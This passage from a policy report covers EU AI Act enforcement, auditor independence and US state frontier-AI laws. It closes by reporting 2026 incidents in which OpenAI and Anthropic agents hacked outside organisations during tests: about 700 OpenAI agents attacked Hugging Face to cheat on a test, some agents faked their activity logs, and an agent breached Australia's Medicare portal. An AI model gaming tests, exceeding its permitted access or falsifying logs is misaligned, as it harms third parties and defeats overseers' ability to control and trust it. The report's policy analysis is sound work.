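The chairs published drafts on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the code appeared on 10 July, three weeks before the duties began.

One dispute was about which risks every developer would have to assess. The first draft's list included large-scale discrimination along with cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could consider but did not have to assess. Campaign groups objected, as did members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. The final version kept four compulsory risks (loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons). It partly met the critics' demands by requiring developers to consider threats to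 fundamental rights, including discrimination, when they look for other risks, but they do not have to test for discrimination every time.

Companies objected mainly to the rules on copyright and outside testing. CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, called the third draft's external risk assessments burdensome. In February 2025 Meta said it would not sign the code as it then stood, and in April the United States government wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. The final code kept outside testing, but a developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early and found no qualified evaluator.

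Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the large developers had separate workshops with the chairs while most other participants were limited to written comments and crowded online meetings. The chairs had a good reason to consult the developers, who knew the most about how to test a model. But the separate workshops also gave the companies more chances to explain why a rule was impractical, and outsiders had few chances to reply. The safety chapter shrank from 16 commitments in the third draft to ten in the final code. This was partly because the chairs merged several commitments, so the count alone doesn't show that the companies weakened the chapter.

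### What the safety chapter asks for

A developer that signs the chapter must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. The framework must define levels of risk and state which ones the developer considers acceptable. If a model's risks are not acceptable, the developer may not develop, release or use it further until it has reduced them. Before releasing a model, the developer must also send the AI Office a report with the test results and its reasons for considering the risks acceptable.

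This is a conditional promise to pause, like the one Anthropic weakened in February 2026, but a regulator checks it. The developer still sets its own limit for acceptable risk, the same weakness as in California. However, the AI Office sees the full framework before anything goes wrong and can challenge a meaningless limit. The public sees less than in California because developers need to publish only summaries, and only where these would help to assess or reduce the risk.

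The code has stricter rules than California on reporting incidents. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights within five days of discovering it, whereas California requires a report only once somebody is hurt. The code allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

### What a signature gives a company

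OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act.

Under Article 55, a company can rely on the code to show that it meets its duties until European standards bodies produce a formal standard. A company that has not signed must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, which it has to design and defend itself. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. It can still act against a signatory that breaks its duties while claiming to follow the code.

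A company can also withdraw its signature. It would then lose the convenience of using the code to show compliance, but the Act's duties would still apply, and only the Union's legislators can repeal them. This is the main difference between the code and the promises that companies made in Washington and Seoul.

### The enforcement steps

For its first year, the AI Office had to supervise companies but had no power to punish them, so it relied on talks. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes an official who said in March that some smaller developers had been forthcoming, but larger ones were hesitant to share information, including the compulsory summary of training data. The office gained its full powers on 2 August 2026.

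| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand documents and answers by a deadline | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| Model evaluation | 92 | Test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it | None |
| Corrective measures | 93 | Require the developer to comply or to reduce a risk | None |
| Market restriction | 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None |
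| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The Commission can skip enforcement steps. For example, it can fine a company that refuses to answer a request even if the Commission has not tested the company's model. Sources disagree about the maximum fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower ceiling of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for refusing information or access. An article on the legal website Mondaq gives the full 3% or €15 million, which matches Article 101. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3% of any larger turnover is more than €15 million.

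The European Commission still prefers talking to developers over formal enforcement. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it describes technical discussions as "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. This saves time when a company cooperates, but a company that wants to delay can keep a discussion going for months.

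Enforcement depends heavily on whether the AI Office has enough staff. Before its powers began, it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to the Commission's answer to a Polish member of the European Parliament (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor companies (carried by KIRO 7). The safety unit is large for a regulator in this field, but the developers it supervises employ thousands.

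A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office and can ask the Commission to request information from a developer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped to set up the Cambridge centre in 2012, chairs the panel. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, would be lead scientific adviser, and that the office had opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. These companies may be useful informants, because they work with a model every day and have little reason to protect its developer.

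### The first requests

The AI Office probably sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the office, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that can't be right, because Borak (2026) reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had been sent requests, according to a Commission spokesman. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend (AFP, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026), which may be where the later date comes from.

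The Commission sent two sets of questions. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. More than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal talks had to explain why and account for their copyright policies. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind received the questions about security.

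Mätzler notes that the letters were headed "Simple request for information". In other parts of EU law, a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, however, the developer "shall supply the information requested", according to the European Commission's *Article 91*, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. The letters therefore seem to have been binding despite their heading.

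When asked about OpenAI's escaped agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission was also building secure facilities to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). These would make Article 92 more useful, because an evaluator without suitable computers has to work on the developer's terms.

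On 6 November the Commission moved from general questions to specific ones, asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also wanted to know how they had changed their safety practices since the incidents, and about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* dates their replies to 24 November.

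In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Its sources were anonymous, and the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. The Commission had not yet announced a finding, an order or a fine.

### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

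The Act exempts research and development on a model before it reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this as a legal problem for any enforcement case over the escapes. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts disagree on whether the exemption applies.

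The companies could argue that legislators exempted research so that scientists would not need legal advice for every experiment. The Commission can answer that Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from developing a model, and Virkkunen says the rules apply throughout a model's life. Her reading seems better for a model that is already on sale, because its developer can hardly claim it has not reached the market. The exemption is a much stronger defence for a model that nobody outside the company has used.

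If the companies win this argument, a developer could run its most dangerous systems internally for months with no duty under the Act to assess them. That would be a serious gap, because an escaped agent can do damage in Europe even if nobody there can buy the model.

### What a fine of 3% is worth

For a developer with $50 billion in annual turnover, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation would be 0.002% of turnover. A European fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times as much.

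A fine deters a breach only if its size multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the gain from the breach. If the Commission discovered half of all breaches, sought fines for one in five of those, and won four in five of its cases, the chance of paying would be 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 8%.

| Fine | Amount | Share of turnover | Expected cost at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's maximum for one violation | $1 million | 0.002% | $80,000 |
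| The European maximum | $1.5 billion | 3% | $120 million |
| A tenth of the European maximum | $150 million | 0.3% | $12 million |

The maximum European fine is just enough to deter a developer that would save $100 million by skipping outside tests. A fine of a tenth of the maximum is far too small. If the Commission discovered only one breach in ten, even the maximum fine would have an expected cost of $24 million.

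The Commission rarely imposes fines close to the legal maximum. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that caps fines at 10% of turnover. Lawfare puts 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion, so the cap would be more than €30 billion. The total was about 3% of that or less. It was still a large sum, and a regulator has good reasons to save the maximum for the worst cases, but a developer assessing its risks will look at past fines as well as the statute.

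Fines also take a long time. Euronews (2026) reports that the Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025 over misleading verification marks and its advertising practices. The Commission had opened the case two years earlier. Companies can then appeal, and in 2022 a European court annulled a €1.06 billion fine that the Commission had imposed on Intel in 2009. By the end of a two-year case, an AI developer may have replaced the model in question several times.

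Detection is also weak. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked the whole picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Even an honest developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about, so in those cases a larger fine would help only if it made developers watch their agents more closely.

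Politics affects whether the Commission uses its powers. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to add to tension with the United States. A commissioner who fears new tariffs on European cars may prefer to send more questions instead of opening proceedings.

In an open letter, three research and advocacy groups (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) urged European leaders to go beyond information requests and use every enforcement measure, including fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, so the EU should learn to verify claims about compute and test results. Verification would probably help more than heavier penalties, because better detection raises the expected penalty for every breach, even if fines stay well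 below the maximum.

Removing a model from the market could cost a developer more than any fine. If a developer with $50 billion in annual sales made a fifth of them in Europe, a year's ban would cost it $10 billion in sales. But the Commission would be reluctant to cut off customers who already relied on the model, so the threat of a ban is most believable soon after the model's release.

### The Omnibus and the delayed deadlines

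The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Most of these rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament gave final approval on 16 June 2026, and the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

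The rules now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. For AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports that the Omnibus also added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

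The case for the delay was mainly practical. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and several member states had not chosen an authority to enforce the rules. Without a standard, the maker of a recruitment tool might spend a lot of money on tests that an inspector later rejected, a loss that only large companies could afford. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause on parts of the Act for similar reasons.

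Opponents of the delay were concerned about the people these systems are used to assess. Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation* reports that 31 organisations wrote to Virkkunen in September 2025 asking for the Act to start on time. Someone rejected for a job in 2027 because of a faulty program loses protections they would have had under the original timetable. The delay also penalised companies that had prepared for the first deadline, since they had paid for compliance while their competitors waited.

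The Commission insisted that its changes were minor. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* casts doubt on this and mentions pressure from the United States. Both the practical reasons and the pressure were real, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Some delay was probably justified, because rules are difficult to enforce fairly when nobody knows how to follow them. But the lack of standards is a worrying reason for delay, because companies supply many of the experts who write European standards. An industry that dislikes a deadline therefore has some influence over whether the standards are ready in time. This influence matters even if nobody stalls deliberately. As in the flood plain problem, a company that expects a postponement has less reason to prepare, and legislators find it harder to refuse one if enough companies are unprepared.

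The dates for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. This may be partly because their code of practice was ready, though late, and only a few companies had to follow it. The agent incidents can't be the reason, because Parliament voted on the Omnibus before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them in July.

Changing a date in the AI Act took eight months and required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments, whereas Trump revoked Biden's executive order in a day. A developer that wanted a similar delay to Article 55 would have to persuade both bodies in public. But it could now cite this change as a precedent, as could a recruitment company that wanted a further delay beyond December 2027.

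## Independent auditors and the later state laws in the United States

The European Union checks AI developers through a public office with more than 140 staff. No American state has a comparable office, and SB 53 leaves most of the checking to the companies. From 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire private auditors, and California is writing rules on who may do such audits. Whether private audits improve enforcement depends mainly on who chooses the auditors and what happens to auditors who lie.

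### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, the Johns Hopkins professor who later advised Newsom, and Jack Clark, who went on to co-found Anthropic, proposed a system of private oversight in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Under their plan, the government decides what result it wants and licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or non-profits. Every AI developer must buy oversight from one of these regulators. The regulator writes detailed rules for its clients and checks that they comply, while the government checks the regulators.

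Suppose a legislature decided that no more than one in 10,000 determined attempts to get help with a nerve agent may succeed. One private regulator might run automated attacks on its clients' models every night, and another might pay chemists to spend a month testing each new model. A developer could choose whichever regulator was cheaper or less disruptive. In theory it could not choose a laxer limit, because a regulator has to show that its methods achieve the government's target or lose its licence.

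The plan is meant to make regulation faster and more expert. The legislature sets the target, and private regulators can change their tests whenever models change. They can also pay engineers more than a state agency can, and they profit if they invent a better test.

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark's longer version, which they have since updated, argues that present rules lack technical content. European and American frameworks call for companies to assess risks but do not specify how to measure them or how much risk is acceptable. Governments expect standards bodies to supply these details, but the main international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, mostly has businesses set their own objectives and document how they pursue them.

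Hadfield and Clark also object to leaving such choices to standards bodies, whose committees consist largely of engineers employed by the companies that will use the standards. The public usually has to buy the standards, and Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 on AI. Private standards worked well in 1836, when the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia published rules to stop riverboat boilers from exploding, because everyone agreed on the goal. But how much bias to tolerate in a hiring program is a political question, so they want elected governments to answer it and engineers to work out how to comply.

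The plan works only if the government can measure the result. It can test how a model answers questions about nerve agents, but it can't measure each year how well a regulator prevents a catastrophe that happens once in 50 years. A lax regulator could therefore keep its licence for decades because its clients had been lucky.

Developers also have reason to look for a regulator that finds nothing wrong. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses a mathematical model of regulatory markets to examine whether private regulators would survive or let AI companies buy them. It recommends that the government pay regulators by default and withhold payment from any that miss dangerous conduct they should have caught. If regulators earn money only for each violation they find, developers learn to behave well around the vigilant ones, which then earn nothing.

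A simple calculation shows how strong the temptation is. Suppose an auditor has *n* clients of equal value, and one of them has broken the rules. An honest report loses that client. A lenient report keeps it, but with probability *q* the government finds out and revokes the auditor's licence, which costs it all *n* clients. Honesty pays if

*q* × *n* > 1, or *q* > 1 ÷ *n*

An auditor with 50 clients will be honest if the government catches just over 2% of lenient reports, but for an auditor with four clients, that share must exceed 25%. Frontier AI has few developers, so its auditors would have few clients. The government could recheck many more audits, or it could assign the auditors itself, so that auditors no longer lose clients by reporting honestly.

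### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how economists tested both remedies on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the state's pollution board.

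The board recertified auditors every two years, could strike off those that lied, and let an audit firm serve the same plant for at most three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and the board hardly used the reports because it assumed they were inaccurate. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. At the price plants paid, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

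The study covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a random half of them were audited under a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, typically ten days after the audit. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

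Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution also fell at the plants under the new system. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that it was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual variation. The dirtiest plants improved most, and the board kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. Honest audits probably reduced pollution only because an authority was ready to act on them.

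Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although other evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

The finding about incentives probably applies to AI better than the method of checking does. A second engineer can sample the same chimney, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether a developer followed a vaguely worded safety framework. Rechecks would work best on facts, such as whether the company ran a test it had promised or when its staff first noticed an incident. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, far more than are likely to understand frontier models. A developer would also resist letting a randomly chosen firm see its trade secrets.

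Both systems can also miss misconduct between audits. The Gujarat plants knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls only on those days. An AI model may likewise behave better during a test than afterwards.

A central fund would be easier to copy because New York and Illinois will already be charging large developers for the cost of administering their AI laws. Either state could add the auditors' fees to that charge.

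### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in June 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to a clash between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' desire for stronger rules.

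The amendments brought the law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million. Large developers are again those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

New York's law is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The developer's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, which gives the attorney general an argument against the vague wording that SB 53 allows. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and require further reports without new legislation.

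However, the law does not require an audit and has no whistleblower protections. Like California's law, it counts the theft of model weights as an incident only if somebody is hurt.

### Illinois and its yearly audit

Illinois enacted the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in the summer of 2026. Of the three states with broad frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

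A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. The auditor may see everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. It reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where and why the developer departed from the rules, and how well the developer's internal controls work. The lead auditor signs the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state.

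This supplies part of the verification that SB 53 lost in September 2025. But the auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed its own framework, so a developer with weak promises can get a clean report. The developer can stop the auditor from taking notes or removing documents. This protects secrets but makes it harder for anyone to recheck the auditor's work the way the engineers did in Gujarat. The Act guarantees the state only a redacted report.

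Illinois also has the developer choose and pay its auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. However, the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep the client still has a reason to be lenient. Having the state appoint the auditor, or choosing one at random from a list of approved firms, would remove most of this incentive.

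The fine may be too small even to make a developer commission an audit. If a thorough audit costs $5 million a year, a developer that skipped three would save $15 million and pay at most $7 million in fines, assuming a court counted each missing audit as one violation. Most large developers would probably comply anyway to protect their reputations. In Gujarat, where plants could be closed for failing to submit an audit, about three in ten still submitted none, some because they claimed to be exempt.

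### California's two laws on auditors

California has regulated the auditors before requiring frontier developers to use them. Newsom signed both of its laws on 9 September 2026.

| Law | Main duty | Rules on the auditor's independence | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers publish and follow a safety framework; all frontier developers report incidents within 72 hours | None, because the law requires no audit | Large developers: up to $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 1 January 2027 |
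| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit for large developers | Neither party has a financial interest in the other; pay does not depend on the result | Large developers: up to $1 million, then $3 million, including for a missing audit | Company registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | A state agency sets criteria for approving "independent verification organizations"; developers need not use one | No operational or management dependence on the client; market-rate pay that does not depend on the result | An organisation can lose its approval | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
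| California, AB 1405 | Anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law must register | No interest likely to impair independence; no job negotiations with the client during the audit | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general | 1 January 2029 |

SB 813 was at first much closer to Hadfield and Clark's plan. According to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, the first version had the attorney general designate private bodies for three-year terms to set standards and certify AI models. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* adds that certification could protect a developer in lawsuits over harm from its model. This protection would have encouraged developers to accept oversight without requiring it, but it also gave them a reason to choose the easiest certifier, and a bad certificate could have left victims without compensation.

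Legislators removed that protection from the bill, which California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) credits to an organisation called Fathom. By January 2026 the bill proposed a state commission instead, but legislators later removed that too. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, an audit that meets the new standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the jury that it passed the audit, and the victim can respond that the auditor was careless. This is a better rule than immunity, though it gives developers less reason to volunteer for audits.

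AB 1405 also became weaker. According to the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final version bans job negotiations only during the audit and otherwise relies on a general rule against conflicts of interest, so an auditor could apply for a job with the client within days of finishing.

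State officials estimated that the 2025 version of AB 1405, which would create the register, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, although auditors' fees would cover some of it (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). The register should also be useful beyond frontier AI, because another new California law requires child safety audits of companion chatbots, as the law firm WilmerHale notes on Mondaq.

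The timetable is awkward because Illinois developers must start hiring auditors a year before California's register opens. Illinois requires these auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for frontier AI. California's agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and their findings could help Illinois if they are ready in time.

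### The federal threat

Congress could override all these laws with a single act. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban that July, shortly before SB 53 took its final form.

President Trump then tried to discourage state laws without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 created a group of Justice Department lawyers to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money, and asked his advisers to draft a national law that would displace state rules. According to the National Law Review, Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later. Illinois went further the following year, so the order does not seem to have deterred either state much, though it may have discouraged others.

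A court could strike down a state law without any new act of Congress, but the grounds are uncertain. Federal lawyers might argue that a state is regulating business beyond its borders, but in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork sales even though nearly all the pigs were raised in other states. A developer might instead argue that compulsory disclosure violates its freedom of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech. That precedent threatens a duty to publish opinions about acceptable risk more than it threatens a duty to report that a model broke into a hospital's computers.

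By late November 2026 Congress had not passed a frontier AI law, and no court appears to have struck down any of the four laws in the table. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes federal policy, including the White House Accord, as mostly voluntary. Several bipartisan bills would require independent audits, incident reports and pre-release tests. A federal law could replace the state rules with stricter ones or remove them without a replacement.

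A developer can follow a federal rule instead of the Illinois Act if state officials designate that rule, which must require audits at least as demanding as the Act's. New York allows a similar substitution only for incident reports, and the developer must still send the state a copy. Like SB 53's clause on federal rules, these provisions cannot stop Congress from passing a weaker law.

### One national rule or several state ones

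Developers complain most about duplication. After an incident, a company may have to notify offices in California, New York and Illinois, under two deadlines. It must also renew its registration every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. For now this is a small burden for a company with more than $500 million in revenue, because it can write one report and send it to all three states by the earlier deadline. The burden would grow if one state refused to recognise another's auditors.

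Expertise is a better reason for a national rule. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and three state offices will compete with each other and with the companies to hire them. Federal agencies also hold classified information about biological and nuclear weapons that a state auditor may need but can't get. A model built in California can also do damage anywhere, so people in the other 49 states can fairly claim a say in the rules.

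Hochul, quoted by Andrews, defended New York's law by saying the federal government "lags behind". Supporters of state action often add that states can experiment and copy what works, an argument that goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis in 1932. That argument is weaker for frontier AI than for school policy, because the same few companies operate in all three states and will probably follow the strictest rule everywhere. Researchers would then have no comparison group like the one in Gujarat. They will still learn from Illinois, for example, what an audit costs and whether auditors find anything.

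State laws also give some protection against repeal. Biden's reporting rules ended when a single executive order was revoked, whereas abolishing compulsory frameworks would now require action by three state legislatures or by Congress. A national law would again leave only one measure to repeal, though repealing it would be harder than revoking an executive order.

There is some agreement on what a national law might contain. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The three state laws already share a definition of a frontier model, a revenue test and most of a framework, so Congress could adopt those parts with little drafting.

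Agreeing on whether the national rule should be a minimum or a maximum would be harder. Federal medical privacy law sets a minimum, so states can protect patients more strictly, while federal airline law stops states from regulating fares and routes. If Congress followed the airline model and left audits out of the national rule, it could end the Illinois scheme before anyone had carried out the first audit.

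## How governments and companies responded to the AI agent incidents of 2026

The new rules had their first serious test in the summer of 2026, while Congress was still deciding whether to replace them. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, broke into outside organisations' computers while OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing the agents. Nobody was physically hurt. The developers mostly decided for themselves what to disclose and when.

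### Hugging Face, Anthropic's tests and the Medicare portal

On 16 July, Hugging Face, whose website lets developers share models and data, announced a break-in without knowing who was responsible. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI took responsibility five days later. About 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face's servers, essentially to cheat on a cybersecurity test.

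On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, and blamed a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner. Anadolu Agency reported at the time that the tests went back to April. By the end of September Anthropic had reported a fourth case (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

Disclosure was slowest in the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of test and training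 runs. The company emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after its staff recorded it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

If OpenAI had discovered the breach on 12 August and both states' deadlines had applied, the company would have had to report it by 15 August under New York's 72-hour deadline and by 27 August under California's 15-day deadline.

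Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, and that investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later apologised to members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

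Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though the government may introduce one in 2027. The National Herald's *Albanese raises concerns with OpenAI over Australian health data access* reports that the inquiry would consider criminal charges, though the article's date for the breach, 18 July, conflicts with the tabled documents. A prosecution could be difficult, because hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend".

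Ordinary data breach laws are a poor substitute for requiring AI developers to report break-ins by their agents. These laws generally require the organisation that lost the data to report the loss, because intruders can't be expected to report themselves. But when a developer's own agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the developer may know long before the victim does.

| Incident | When it happened | How outsiders learned of it | Duty on the developer to report | Consequences by early December 2026 |
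|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | The victim announced it on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | None under SB 53, according to a state official; disputed in the EU | California sued OpenAI under older laws; federal and EU investigators asked for information |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | Anthropic announced three cases on 30 July and a fourth later | None under SB 53; disputed in the EU | Federal and EU investigators asked for information |
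| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI emailed the government on 10 September, and the prime minister announced it two weeks later | No dedicated AI law in Australia | Apology, government inquiry, possible new law |

### Why SB 53 did not cover the attack

California officials discussed the Hugging Face attack at a legislative hearing on 10 August. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

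OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to a California Assembly analysis, the bill's final amendments limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm".

The state might have relied instead on the law's rule about models that deceive their developers, which applies even if nobody is hurt. Some of the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and the exemption for tests designed to provoke deception probably didn't cover a test of hacking. However, the deception must also materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, and a court might not find that an attempt to cheat on a test did so.

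A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable for the attacks that any large company suffers, but legislators could easily have written a separate rule for attacks that a developer's own model carries out.

Senator Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. He is probably right, because the bill would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if that harm had not yet happened. New York's legislature passed a bill with a similar definition in 2025. A spokesman for the bill's sponsor told San Francisco Public Press, in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, that the definition could include "events that haven't yet led to harm".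 Governor Hochul's amendments later brought the law closer to California's.

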